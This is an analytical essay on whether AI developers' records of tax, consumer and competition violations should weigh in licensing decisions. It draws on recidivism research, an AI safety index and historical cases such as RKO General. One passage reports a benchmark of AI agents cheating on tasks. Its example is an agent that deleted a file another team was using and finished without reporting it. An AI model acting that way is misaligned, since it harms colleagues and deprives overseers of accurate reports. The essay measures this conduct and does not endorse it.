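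This arithmetic doesn't help in judging the young laboratories, because they have no such penalties to divide. Meta has had two in 22 years, or one every 11 years. If Anthropic, founded in 2021, had the same chance of a penalty each year, it would still have a better than 60 percent chance of getting through its first five years without one. The true chance is probably higher, since companies start small and cases are slow. Google was nearly 19 when the Commission fined it over shopping, and Facebook was 15 when it agreed to the FTC's penalty. OpenAI is about 11. A short clean record is therefore weak evidence of good character.

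### Conduct that leaves no record

A violation appears in the table only if someone noticed it, had the power to act and chose to. Companies that attract attention also face more enforcement, because after one big case, regulators and private lawyers know where to look for the next.

Countries punish the same conduct differently. The EU's Android case and the American search case both concerned how Google made its search engine the default on other companies' devices. Google paid €4.1 billion, before interest, in the EU case. It paid no fine in the American case, because the US government's civil monopoly cases normally end in orders to change conduct. The amount a company has paid therefore partly reflects how much business it does in Europe.

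The problem is worse for Chinese developers, because Chinese authorities have strong powers over their own companies but publish less about how they use them. Western agencies also investigate Chinese laboratories, but they look mainly at how a company treats users in their own countries. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. A short list of known violations in China may mean only that others have not been made public.

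A company's tax record is harder to examine than its consumer-protection or antitrust record. American tax audits are confidential, and a dispute usually becomes public only when it reaches court or grows so large that a listed company has to tell its investors. Alphabet reported $12.1 billion of "unrecognized tax benefits" in June 2026, meaning tax savings it has claimed or expects to claim but the authorities might not allow. Its accounts do not break that figure down by dispute, so an outsider cannot tell whether it reflects ordinary disagreements about prices or something worse. A privately held laboratory does not have to publish even the total.

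## Does past law-breaking predict how a company will behave?

Past law-breaking predicts future law-breaking of the same kind, at least for individuals. The evidence for companies is weaker, partly because nearly every large company has some violation on its record. It is much less clear that a company that breaks one kind of law is more likely to break another, and there is almost no evidence on whether a company's legal record predicts how safely it will handle AI.

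### People who offend again

The best study, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* by Egan, Matvos and Seru, covers individuals rather than companies. It uses the records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, seven percent of whom had a record of misconduct. The study counts customer complaints that ended in a settlement as well as findings by courts and regulators, so an adviser could have a record without a court ruling against him. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

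That is a large difference, but new cases were rare even among past offenders. In a typical year about 3 percent of them had one, compared with about 0.6 percent of advisers overall, though these figures include only misconduct that was caught. A regulator should certainly inspect past offenders first, but if it banned them, most of the people it banned would have done nothing wrong in any one year.

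About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but other firms hired some of them, which partly undid the punishment. Misconduct rates also varied a lot between firms. At some of the largest, more than 15 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and firms with persistent misconduct stayed in business alongside firms with clean records. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and sell to customers who know little about finance. If they are right, dismissing the offenders at such a firm would not help much, because it would hire others like them. For the same reason, replacing the executives responsible for Birch's broken promise might not help much.

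The study covered hundreds of thousands of advisers who did similar work under the same rules. Nobody can repeat it for frontier AI developers because there are perhaps a dozen of them.

### Companies that offend again

In the first large count of violations by companies, the criminologist Edwin Sutherland (1945) found 547 adverse decisions by courts and commissions against the 70 largest American industrial and trading corporations. Every company had at least one, and the average was 7.8. The decisions came under antitrust, false advertising, labour relations and intellectual property law. Criminal courts made only 49 of them.

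For his 1949 book, *White Collar Crime*, Sutherland also counted decisions against the companies under other types of law, including financial fraud and wartime regulations. The count rose to 980, or 14 per company, over corporate lifetimes that averaged about 45 years, according to Simpson, a later criminologist. All but two of the companies had at least two decisions against them. The first edition concealed the companies' names, so it could not cite the decisions and readers could not easily check them.

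A regulator applying a fit-and-proper test needs to know which companies are worse than the others. These figures are of limited use for that, though they are often taken to show that big companies are habitual offenders. An average of 14 decisions per company over 45 years is about one every three years. Even if all 70 companies had been equally law-abiding and the decisions had fallen on them at random, almost every company would have had two or more, so a record of repeated decisions does not distinguish the worse companies from the rest.

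Clinard and Yeager (1984) came closer to answering that question in *Illegal Corporate Behavior, 1975-1976*. They looked for every action that 24 federal agencies had started or completed over two years against 582 of the largest public companies in the United States. About 60 percent of the companies had faced at least one. Of the 477 manufacturers, 300 had faced at least one, with an average of 4.8 each. Eighty-three manufacturers had faced five or more, and one company in the study had faced 62.

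Those figures imply about 1,440 actions, or three per manufacturer. If the agencies had distributed these at random, only about 23 manufacturers would have faced none, so violations were concentrated in some companies. But the companies' character may not be the reason. Large companies made up less than half of the sample and faced more than 70 percent of the actions. Carmakers, drug companies and oil refiners accounted for almost half of all violations. A single inspection could also lead to several actions, and not every action ended in a finding.

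Clinard and Yeager left out banking, insurance, transport, communications and utilities because those industries were already strictly regulated or licensed. Their study therefore omits many of the industries that use fit-and-proper tests, which is another problem with applying its results to licensing.

More recently, Monaco (2021) reported in *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* that between 10 and 20 percent of the US Justice Department's recent significant corporate criminal resolutions involved a company that had already made one with the department. A resolution here is a guilty plea or a deal that avoids prosecution.

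Monaco's figure is the share of current offenders who had offended before, whereas a regulator wants the share of past offenders who will offend again. To work that out, the regulator would also need to know how many companies have an earlier resolution, which Monaco did not say. Suppose, for illustration, that companies with an earlier resolution accounted for 15 percent of new cases. If they made up 1 percent of large companies, each would be about 17 times as likely as any other company to appear in a new case. If they made up 15 percent, they would be no more likely to appear than the others.

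Findings about repeat offending in cartels, in which companies secretly fix prices or divide up markets, depend heavily on what counts as a repeat offence. In 2010 the economist John Connor listed many companies that had belonged to more than one international cartel since 1990. But a year later, in *Recidivism Eliminated*, Werden, Hammond and Barnett, three officials in the Justice Department's antitrust division, found hardly any companies that had joined a new cartel after an American conviction since 1999.

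Both can be right, because a company may belong to several cartels at once and be punished for them one at a time. Those penalties show that the company broke the law widely, but not that it reoffended after being punished. But officials can count only the cartels they discover, so they may miss some reoffending.

The Swiss drug company Roche pleaded guilty in 1997 to fixing the price of citric acid while it was still fixing the price of vitamins, and one of its executives lied to investigators that year to hide the vitamin cartel. An AI regulator should probably care more about that lie than about the price-fixing.

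### From one area of law to another

An AI regulator mainly wants to know whether a company will hide a safety incident or skip an evaluation, not whether it will fix prices again. To use a price-fixing record for this purpose, the regulator needs evidence that misconduct in one area predicts misconduct in another.

Monaco assumed that past law-breaking predicts how a company will behave. She told prosecutors to start from the view that all prior misconduct is potentially relevant, however different from the current case, because a company's record "speaks directly to" its commitment to obeying the law. This is plausible, since the same senior managers decide how much to spend on compliance of every kind. But she offered no data, and her example of a company investigated in turn over antitrust, tax and sanctions was hypothetical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022)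 objected that the department's new policies did not appear to be supported by data. The Chamber represents the businesses those policies would burden, but its complaint seems fair on this point.

Accounting researchers have tested whether companies that are aggressive on tax are also aggressive in financial reporting, and their results conflict. Frank, Lynch and Rego (2009) estimated how aggressively American public companies reduced their taxable income and how aggressively they increased the profits they reported to shareholders. The two were strongly correlated. Companies could do both in the same year because tax law and accounting standards define income differently.

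Lennox, Lisowsky and Pittman (2013) studied alleged accounting fraud and generally found that tax-aggressive companies were less likely to commit it. They warned that the result depended partly on how they measured tax aggressiveness.

The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because one predicts aggressive accounting, which may be legal, and the other predicts fraud. Fraud can also make a company's tax return look less aggressive, since a company that invents profits may have to pay tax on them to keep its tax return consistent with its accounts. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2004) estimated that 27 companies accused of inflating their earnings had paid a total of $320 million in tax on profits that did not exist.

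Both studies inferred tax aggressiveness from published accounts, so they provide little evidence about companies that have broken tax law. Their results are most relevant to lawful avoidance and to disputes like Meta's over the value of its technology. They give a regulator no good reason to treat a low tax bill as a sign of dishonesty elsewhere. Tax evasion might well be different because it involves deceiving an authority, but neither study tested that.

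Raghunandan (2021) examined wage theft, which means paying workers less than the law requires. It was more common at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten their earnings targets, which suggests that managers were underpaying staff to reach them. Wage theft also tended to come before financial misconduct, and companies became more likely to turn to financial misconduct once the authorities had caught them underpaying workers.

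That last result is a problem for any regulator that gives credit for fixing an old violation. A company under pressure to hit a target may stop one violation and start another. If the same happens in AI, a developer that has cleaned up its consumer practices could still skimp on safety testing to meet a launch date. But this is only an analogy. Underpaying workers raises profits fairly directly, which helps a company meet an earnings target, while the link between an old consumer case and a skipped safety test is looser.

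Some evidence suggests that past law-breaking predicts how individuals behave too. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record outside work, which could include traffic offences, were more likely to commit accounting fraud. This gives some support to the FCA's view that Jonathan Burrows's unpaid train fares were relevant to his job. It does not show that a company's record predicts its behaviour in the same way, because the record stays with the company even if it replaces its chief executive.

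### Do legal records match AI safety ratings?

The most direct comparison available uses the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them from 0 to 4.3 in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

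| Developer | Index score | Grade | Tax, consumer and competition record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | No major finding |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | No major finding |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Heavy, mainly competition |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Heavy, mainly consumer protection |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No large penalty known |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | One large competition fine |
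| xAI | 0.65 | F | Two smaller consumer cases, from companies it joined |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No large penalty known |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No large penalty known |

A lighter legal record doesn't consistently go with a higher grade in the table. The top four rows seem to support using legal records, since the two companies without a major finding score higher than the two with the heaviest records. But xAI, further down, has a much lighter record than Google and a far worse grade.

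Data on these nine companies can't settle the question, because the correlation between a light penalty record and a good safety score changes sign depending on which companies are included. A rank correlation runs from 1, when two rankings agree perfectly, to -1, when one is the reverse of the other. Ranking companies by their final or settled penalties, and leaving out Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, gives a correlation of about 0.46. With only six companies, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in five. Adding the other three, and treating them as having no penalties, changes the correlation to about -0.1.

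The index is also a partly circular test, because a company that had mistreated its users could score badly for some of the same conduct that gave it a legal record. One indicator covers publicly reported safety incidents and how the company responded, and another covers user privacy. Meta's settlement with the states came after the cut-off date, but the allegations behind it were already public.

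A more serious limitation is that the Future of Life Institute could not verify companies' claims, so it had to assume that their official reports were truthful. A regulator would consult a company's record largely to decide whether to believe such reports. If Birch published excellent safety reports that were false, it would get a good grade in the index.

One finding in the index is more relevant to trust. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Two of these companies have no major legal finding against them and two have long records, so their records would not have helped anyone predict which would keep its pledge. Changing a voluntary pledge is not illegal, and a company may have honest reasons to do so.

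Testing the models themselves avoids relying on what companies report. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

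In one test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's legal record is the same for all three models, so it cannot explain the difference. A regulator deciding whether to allow one of these models would learn far more from the test than from that record.

How often a model cheats does seem to depend on which company made it. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent of runs. Yet xAI's legal record is light, and InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports a rate of 50.9 percent for its Grok 4.7. The differences may come from training methods, or from how much each company spends on this problem. A model's tendency to cheat also doesn't measure its developer's honesty, since a developer could release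 a model that cheats often and tell the regulator so.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Even if careless developers break the law more often, a regulator still has to decide how much a particular record should change its opinion. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how.

Suppose 20 of every 100 developers are careless about safety and 80 are careful. A regulator that knows nothing else about Birch should put the chance that Birch is careless at 20 percent. The regulator then learns that Birch has at least one violation on its record. Suppose 90 percent of careless developers do, and so do 60 percent of careful ones, because large companies attract lawsuits. Then 18 careless developers and 48 careful ones have violations. Birch is one of these 66, so the chance that it is careless is 18 in 66, or about 27 percent.

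Now suppose the regulator learns instead that a court has found that Birch deceived a regulator. If the same is true of 30 percent of the 20 careless developers and 5 percent of the 80 careful ones, that makes six careless developers and four careful ones. The chance that Birch is careless rises to six in ten, or 60 percent.

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the share of careless developers who have a given kind of record, divided by the share of careful developers who have one.

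| What the regulator learns | Careless developers, of 20 | Careful developers, of 80 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Birch is careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some violation | 18 | 48 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Proven deception of a regulator | 6 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| No violation in 20 years | 2 | 32 | 0.25 | 6% |
| No violation in 2 years | 16 | 73 | 0.87 | 18% |

The chance in the first row cannot rise much further, whatever one assumes about careless developers. Even if all 20 careless developers had a violation, the chance that a developer with a violation is careless would be only 20 in 68, or 29 percent, because 48 careful developers have one too. A misconduct record is more informative for financial advisers because only 7 percent of them have one. The figures from Egan, Matvos and Seru imply a likelihood ratio of about five for new misconduct.

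In the same example, banning every developer with a violation would keep out 18 of the 20 careless developers, but also 48 of the 80 careful ones. Banning only those that had deceived a regulator would keep out just four careful developers, but it would let in 14 careless ones.

Birch's actual violation, breaking its promise to delete conversations, probably falls between the first two rows. It seems less common among careful companies than a lost antitrust case, but nobody has measured the difference, so the regulator would have to guess.

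A regulator would also have to avoid counting the same misconduct several times. Five violations with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the chance from 20 percent to about 65 percent if they were independent, but they rarely are. A regulator that has already counted Google's shopping fine, for example, learns very little from the PriceRunner damages.

The bottom two rows, which cover clean records, assume that the 90 and 60 percent figures describe companies after 20 years and that the chance of a first violation is the same every year. On these assumptions, 20 years without a violation gives the regulator good reason to trust a company. A clean record at a two-year-old company lowers the chance that it is careless only from 20 to 18 percent, because it has had little time to commit a violation. The true effect is probably smaller, because violations are less likely in a company's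 first years.

OpenAI is older than that, but its record is still forming. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, modeling their suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. If the states win, OpenAI will have a record of violations that were already under way when its record was clean.

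## Is it right to hold past violations against a company?

It is fair to hold a violation against a company that lied to officials or disobeyed an order, as long as the cause of the violation may still be there. It is much harder to justify counting an honest dispute that the company lost. These judgments rest mainly on moral arguments, because nobody has shown that a developer's legal record predicts how safely it handles AI. But most of those arguments support counting only a few kinds of violation.

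### Reasons to count an old violation

State AI laws depend on what developers report, so officials often have to take a company's word. Suppose Birch told a consumer regulator that it had deleted the customer conversations when it knew it had not, and a year later it tells an AI regulator that a safety incident did no harm. Birch could hardly complain if the AI regulator wanted proof, because it has already abused officials' reliance on its word. The regulator would have this reason even without statistics on how often companies that lie do so again.

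Birch could answer that it lied to a different agency about something far less serious, and that it would never mislead anyone about a dangerous model. That may be true, since plenty of people who pad their expenses would report a gas leak honestly. But officials cannot tell which subjects Birch considers important enough to be honest about. This uncertainty mostly justifies asking Birch for proof, and once Birch has provided it, officials have little reason to refuse permission.

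Another worry is that a company may treat fines as a cost of doing business. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose obeying the law would delay Birch's launch by two weeks and cost it $20 million in sales. If Birch treats the penalty as just another expense, it will launch early even if it is certain the state will find out. The legislature could raise the penalty above $20 million, but no penalty would make up for a catastrophe, and Birch might not have the money to pay it.

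Paying a fine and carrying on gives a regulator only weak evidence that a company thinks this way. In *Clockwork Corporations*, a law professor's article on how to punish companies, Diamantis (2018) argues that shareholders, employees and creditors bear most of the cost of a fine, so the managers who made the decision may hardly feel it. If so, many large companies would carry on after a fine, whatever their attitude to the law. A memo in which managers compared the likely fine with the likely profit would be much better evidence.

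A third argument would apply even if a company were certain to run its models safely. The developer of a very capable AI system may gain power over people who had no say in it. The developer should have that power only if it accepts limits set by elected governments, and a company that hides income from the tax authority or ignores a court order does not accept them. For much the same reason, many people would object to a judge who cheated on her taxes, however good her rulings were.

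But a company can oppose a law without rejecting the rule of law, since lobbying, suing and appealing are ordinary ways to disagree in a democracy. Google fought its Android fine for eight years and paid when it lost. A company shows that it rejects the law's authority when it refuses to comply after losing, or hides its conduct so that no court can rule on it. The argument therefore applies to tax evasion and defiance of orders, but to hardly any of companies' open disputes. It also makes a clean record from an undemocratic country less reassuring, because a company could obey every law there without accepting any democratic control.

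Finally, the prospect of exclusion might deter companies from breaking the law. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants the US government to stop buying AI from repeat offenders, partly to give companies a reason to obey the law. A developer that could lose its licence over tax fraud would have a stronger reason to comply.

But a rule passed in 2027 cannot deter a violation from 2017, so the deterrence argument supports counting only what companies do after they know about the rule. Very severe consequences are also hard to use. According to Diamantis, the threat of losing a licence gives prosecutors leverage but also restrains them. After a conviction put the accounting firm Arthur Andersen out of business, prosecutors increasingly made deals that spared large companies a conviction. If a conviction could close a leading AI laboratory, prosecutors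 would have the same reason to make a deal, and the company would have a stronger reason to hide its offence. A milder consequence that officials were willing to impose might deter more.

### The penalty is paid, or the offence has nothing to do with AI

Birch could also complain that a court has already dealt with its broken promise, so a regulator who refuses it a licence is punishing it twice. American courts have generally rejected this complaint when officials barred someone from an industry. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that a debarment order in banking was remedial, not a second punishment, because it served to protect the industry.

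That distinction is sound, but the effect may be the same for a company that loses its main business. Diamantis counts such exclusions as punishment whatever the courts call them. If a regulator says it is only protecting the public, it ought to be able to name the danger and lift the exclusion once the danger has gone. A five-year ban that ignores how the company behaves during that time looks like extra punishment.

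The objection that an offence is unrelated to AI depends on how closely good conduct in one area is linked to good conduct in others. Some ancient philosophers held that nobody could have one virtue without having them all. If that were true of companies, a regulator could treat any proven fraud as a warning about the rest of a company's conduct. Most commentators reject the idea for people, and Diamantis says nobody yet knows whether some version of it holds for companies.

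In *Corporate Vice*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that different companies should meet different standards, because a casino's vices may differ from a mining company's. She ties the standard to the part of human life that each kind of company is supposed to serve. An AI regulator could accept that and ask which failings would make a company bad at developing dangerous technology. Concealing faults would clearly count, while overcharging for advertising probably would not.

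### Can a company have a character that lasts?

The managers who broke Birch's promise may have left, and perhaps most of the engineers have too. If a company is only the people who work there, its old record describes what other people did.

In *The Law's Missing Account of Corporate Character*, Diamantis (2019) argues that a company is more than that. He defines character as a stable tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Under American federal law, what employees do in their jobs counts as the company's own act if they do it at least partly for the company's benefit. So a company has an honest character if something about it leads its employees to tell the truth at work. That could be how it hires, what it pays bonuses for, which files people can open, or what colleagues regard as normal.

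Hasnas (2018), in a reply to the earlier article, suggested that a company's character would then be the same as its employees' character. Diamantis accepts this for very small companies. But a large company hires from a population that includes liars, so it cannot stay honest by luck and needs some way to screen them out or keep them honest at work. Employees who steal from the church collection at weekends might still be honest at work.

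Collins goes further and argues that a company can have a fault that none of its staff has. For example, one employee is forgetful, another is stingy and a third is selfish, and the company's procedures combine these failings so that it treats people callously. The reporting and delegation structure that produces this result can outlast everyone involved, including the chief executive.

Some philosophers doubt that even people have stable characters. In one experiment that Diamantis describes, people who had just found coins in a payphone were significantly more likely to help a stranger who had dropped some papers. If something so small can affect behavior, people's surroundings may matter more than their character. But this reasoning seems to support the idea that companies have stable characters, because an employer creates much of the environment in which its employees act and can keep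 it the same for decades.

The theory of corporate character is still underdeveloped. Caulfield and Laufer (2018) argued against an "ephemeral" notion of corporate character, and Diamantis concedes that his account is incomplete and that researchers are far from knowing all the features that shape employees' behaviour. Although a regulator could not measure a company's character the way it measures a model's performance on a test, it could look for evidence of that character, such as a bonus scheme that rewarded the violation.

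A violation may also be out of character. *Clockwork Corporations* gives the example of a rogue employee whose immediate firing may remove any chance of a repeat. Diamantis would distinguish such a case from a deeper fault by looking at how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether managers took part in it or tolerated it, whether the company had done similar things before, and whether it self-reported the offence. US sentencing guidelines already raise the fine for a company that committed similar misconduct in the previous ten years.

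After years of mergers, sales and new names, it can also be unclear whether today's company is the one that broke the law. *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* (Diamantis, 2019) proposes a two-step test. Investigators identify the feature of the organisation that caused the crime, such as a missing control, and then check whether any present company still has it. Under this test, a company that inherited the feature from the old one is the offender, even if it has new owners. If real reform has removed the feature, the offender no longer exists. When a company splits, any part that inherits the feature is guilty, which sometimes means both parts are.

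That fits how people seem to think about groups. In one set of experiments, participants read about a school in Nazi Germany that switched from teaching Nazi ideology to teaching ordinary academic subjects. They were more likely to judge that a group had lost its identity when a change removed what was bad about it.

Under this test, replacing Birch's managers would not be enough if its product teams still earned bonuses for hoarding customer data. Microsoft's 2013 browser fine would count today only if the company still had the weakness that caused the violation. Twitter's misuse of phone numbers would count against xAI only if the practices behind it had continued after the merger.

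Diamantis meant the test only for criminal law, where the danger is punishing the wrong party. A licensing authority can skip the question of identity and ask whether the fault is still there. It would be sensible to make Birch answer that question, since it knows how its own bonuses work. But the approach would be easy to abuse if officials accepted a new compliance manual as proof of reform.

Some companies do reform. In 2008 the German industrial group Siemens pleaded guilty in one of the largest foreign corruption cases in history. As part of its plea agreement, it replaced much of its top leadership, greatly expanded its compliance programme and made its business partners adopt similar standards. Ten years later, Diamantis called it a role model. He would take away a company's licence only in the rare case where it was beyond reform.

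### Why courts exclude evidence that licensing officials may use

American prosecutors generally may not prove that a defendant committed a crime by showing that he has committed others. The rule protects companies as well as people. It exists because jurors who learn that a man accused of theft is also a bad father may become more willing to convict him of the theft. If past acts can mislead jurors in this way, it may seem odd to let a licensing official rely on them.

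A jury decides whether the defendant did a particular thing on a particular occasion, while the official decides how far to trust an applicant from now on. The official's decision is closer to sentencing, where American judges may consider a defendant's background and character. Refusing a licence also does not find anyone guilty of a new offence.

But officials are as prone to this bias as jurors. An official who has just read about Birch's lie may see danger in an ambiguous test result that he would have passed for Alder. The regulator could guard against this by having technical staff score the tests before they see either company's record. If the regulator later accuses Birch of hiding a particular incident, whether Birch did so is the kind of question juries answer, and its earlier lie should not be enough to prove the accusation.

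### Which violations reveal the most?

Companies cannot always know in advance whether they are breaking the law. A company cannot tell from a rule against unfairly excluding competitors which exclusive contracts a court will consider unfair. In a dispute over transfer pricing (the prices that parts of one company charge each other), the company may have to value technology it has never sold to an outsider. Meta's dispute with the IRS depended on such a valuation.

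Losing such a case in good faith reveals very little about a company's honesty. The table ranks violations from most to least revealing. Examples that do not name a real company are hypothetical.

| What the company did | Tax | Consumer protection | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to officials or destroyed evidence | Hid income from the tax authority | Told a regulator it had deleted data that it kept | A Roche executive lied to investigators about the vitamin cartel |
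| Broke an earlier order or a binding promise to an authority | Ignored a court order to hand over tax records | Twitter used security phone numbers for advertising despite an FTC order (settled) | Microsoft failed to offer the browser choice it had promised |
| Knowingly broke a clear rule | Kept payroll tax that it had deducted from wages | Birch kept conversations it had promised customers it would delete | Secretly agreed prices with a competitor |
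| Broke a clear rule through carelessness | Missed a filing deadline | Billed customers twice because of a software fault | Forgot to notify the authorities of a merger |
| Lost a good-faith dispute over unsettled law | Meta's valuation of its technology | Used a new kind of subscription screen that a court found misleading | Signed an exclusive contract that a court found unfair |

Lying to officials comes first because AI oversight depends heavily on truthful reports. Breaking an order comes next because an authority had told the company exactly what to do, so it cannot plead that the rule was vague. A company that fixes prices also knows the rule, but it has not yet shown that it will continue after the authorities intervene. Lawful tax avoidance does not appear because it is not a violation.

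The facts of a case can change which row it belongs in. If a technical error caused Microsoft's violation, the violation belongs partly in the row for carelessness. TikTok's inaccurate data on parental controls would belong at the top if someone falsified it, but three rows lower if it was a mistake. A single lawsuit can also involve different kinds of conduct. In Google's dispute with Epic Games, the disagreement over how antitrust law applies to app stores belongs near the bottom, while the lost employee chats belong much nearer the top.

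This ranking is based on honesty and willingness to obey, so it gives too little weight to incompetence. A developer that cannot keep track of its customers' bills may also lose track of who can copy its model files. An AI regulator should consider incompetence separately, and a string of careless violations might worry it more than one secret agreement on prices.

The ranking also doesn't account for how much harm a violation did. Meta's settlement with the states was enormous, but its place in the table depends on which allegations were true. If Meta lied about the dangers to children, that would be deliberate deception, but it might have been unsure what the law required when it made some of its design choices. A regulator would have to look at the evidence to decide where the case belongs.

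### Campaigners who argue from track records

Some advocacy groups already use companies' records as an argument about AI, and they look well beyond court judgments. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) wrote *Does Meta Care About User Safety* for EPIC, a privacy group, after Meta announced that it would use AI to assess the risks of new features. They cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which outsiders obtained users' personal data and used it to target voters, and Meta's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. They also cite an internal policy document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

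They argue that if Meta trained its assessment system on its own earlier decisions, the system would learn to approve the kinds of products that Meta had approved before. Meta's corporate character would then persist in the system itself, although this depends on how Meta trains it. The policy document is also better evidence of that character than a rogue employee's mistake would be, because the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

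Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want regulators to require risk assessments that independent experts and the public can examine. They do not conclude that Meta should stop developing AI. Their position is reasonable given their evidence, much of which is press reports and criticism that no court has tested. Such evidence may justify checking a company's work but would be a poor basis for closing it down.

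Accountable Tech (2023), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published a collection of their broken promises as senators prepared to question technology executives about AI. In one example, OpenAI banned political campaigns from using ChatGPT to produce messages aimed at particular groups of voters, but did not enforce the ban for months. In another, YouTube promised to stop showing personalised advertising on children's videos after a $170 million fine in 2019, but four years later researchers found evidence that such advertising still targeted children.

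Counting broken promises gives a regulator something to judge young companies by. OpenAI had no major legal finding against it, but it had already made public commitments and failed to keep at least one. But Accountable Tech set out to find failures and did not count the promises that companies kept. A test based on a list of broken promises would also favour companies that promise nothing. A developer that never pledged to pause at certain danger levels would look more reliable than the four that made such pledges and later weakened them.

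### Trusting no developer at all

The same groups have also proposed rules that would make a company's character matter much less. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) warns that, given the stakes, "blind trust in their benevolence is not an option". The groups want governments to enforce existing laws vigorously, ban some uses of AI, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful. They compare this with drug approval, where a company must submit evidence from several rounds of trials and only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market.

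Under this approach, a clean record also counts for little. Alder would have to prove as much as Birch and would get no credit for never having deceived anyone. This treats two companies with equally dangerous models more fairly, and it doesn't reward a young company for a clean record it has mainly because it is young. It would also protect the public from an honest developer's mistakes.

Some reasons to count violations remain under zero trust. Officials would no longer rely on a company's word, so its record would matter much less as evidence of its honesty. But counting violations could still deter companies from breaking the law, so the AI Now Institute can consistently hold that companies should not be "grading their own homework" and that repeat offenders should lose government contracts. Test results also would not satisfy someone who thinks that only law-abiding companies deserve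 power over dangerous technology.

It is also hard for regulators to oversee a company without trusting it at all. Even drug approval depends on honest data, because the drug company runs the trials and submits the results. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC would reduce this dependence for AI by giving independent auditors full access to a developer's data and systems. Few auditors have anything like that access now, so it still matters whether a company has lied to officials in the past.

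## What happens when an important company is found unfit?

Authorities seldom shut down a company that many people depend on, even after finding serious misconduct. They are more likely to put it under a supervisor, limit its growth, or let a minor subsidiary take the punishment. Companies sometimes lose their licences, but in the best-known American broadcasting case this took more than twenty years, and the company was able to sell most of its stations.

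### RKO General loses its licences, slowly

The General Tire and Rubber Company owned RKO General, which owned some of the most influential radio and television stations in the United States. In 1965 a rival challenged the renewal of RKO's television licence in Los Angeles. The rival later alleged that General Tire favoured suppliers that bought advertising on RKO's stations, which may break antitrust law. Other rivals made similar claims about RKO's Boston station, and the FCC made the Los Angeles and New York renewals depend on the Boston case.

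While the case continued, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated General Tire, which eventually admitted to bribery abroad and secret cash funds for political contributions at home. In June 1980 the FCC refused to renew any of the three licences. It relied on the advertising deals, the parent's misconduct, RKO's inaccurate financial reports and its lack of candour during the proceedings.

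The appeals court's opinion, *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Mikva, 1981), rejected most of this reasoning. The advertising deals dated from the early 1960s, when the law was unsettled, and the FCC had earlier decided that much the same conduct did not disqualify RKO. Mikva also doubted that the FCC could predict RKO's future behaviour from what the company had done between 1961 and 1964. The financial reports were wrong, but the FCC had not held a hearing on whether RKO knew that. Mikva agreed with the FCC that the bribes and secret funds were "not disqualifying by themselves", though the FCC could count them in support of its other reasons.

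The lack of candour was enough on its own to find RKO unfit. In January 1976 RKO told the FCC that the allegations against its parent, General Tire, had no factual or legal foundation, although General Tire had been answering the SEC's questions about its overseas operations since May 1975. General Tire told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings in February 1976, but RKO did not tell the FCC until May. RKO argued that nobody had been misled. Mikva replied, quoting an older Supreme Court case, that "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed."

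So concealing facts from the licensing authority mattered more than a doubtful antitrust violation or the parent company's bribery. But the court upheld only the loss of the Boston licence, because RKO had concealed the facts in that proceeding. It sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC, which could decide how much the Boston finding should count there.

Congress soon saved the New York station by requiring the FCC to renew the licence of any commercial station on the main television band if it moved to a state that had no such station. In 1983 RKO moved the station's official home to Secaucus, New Jersey.

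In August 1987 an FCC judge, Edward Kuhlmann, ruled that RKO should lose its remaining fourteen stations. According to TIME's *Turning Off RKO's Licenses*, the misdeeds he cited included overcharging advertisers on 55 percent of invoices during 17 months in 1983 and 1984. If he was right, RKO was cheating its customers within two years of finally losing its Boston station, so the loss had not reformed it. The chairman of RKO's parent told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the allegations were either wrong or had "no bearing on our fitness as a broadcaster".

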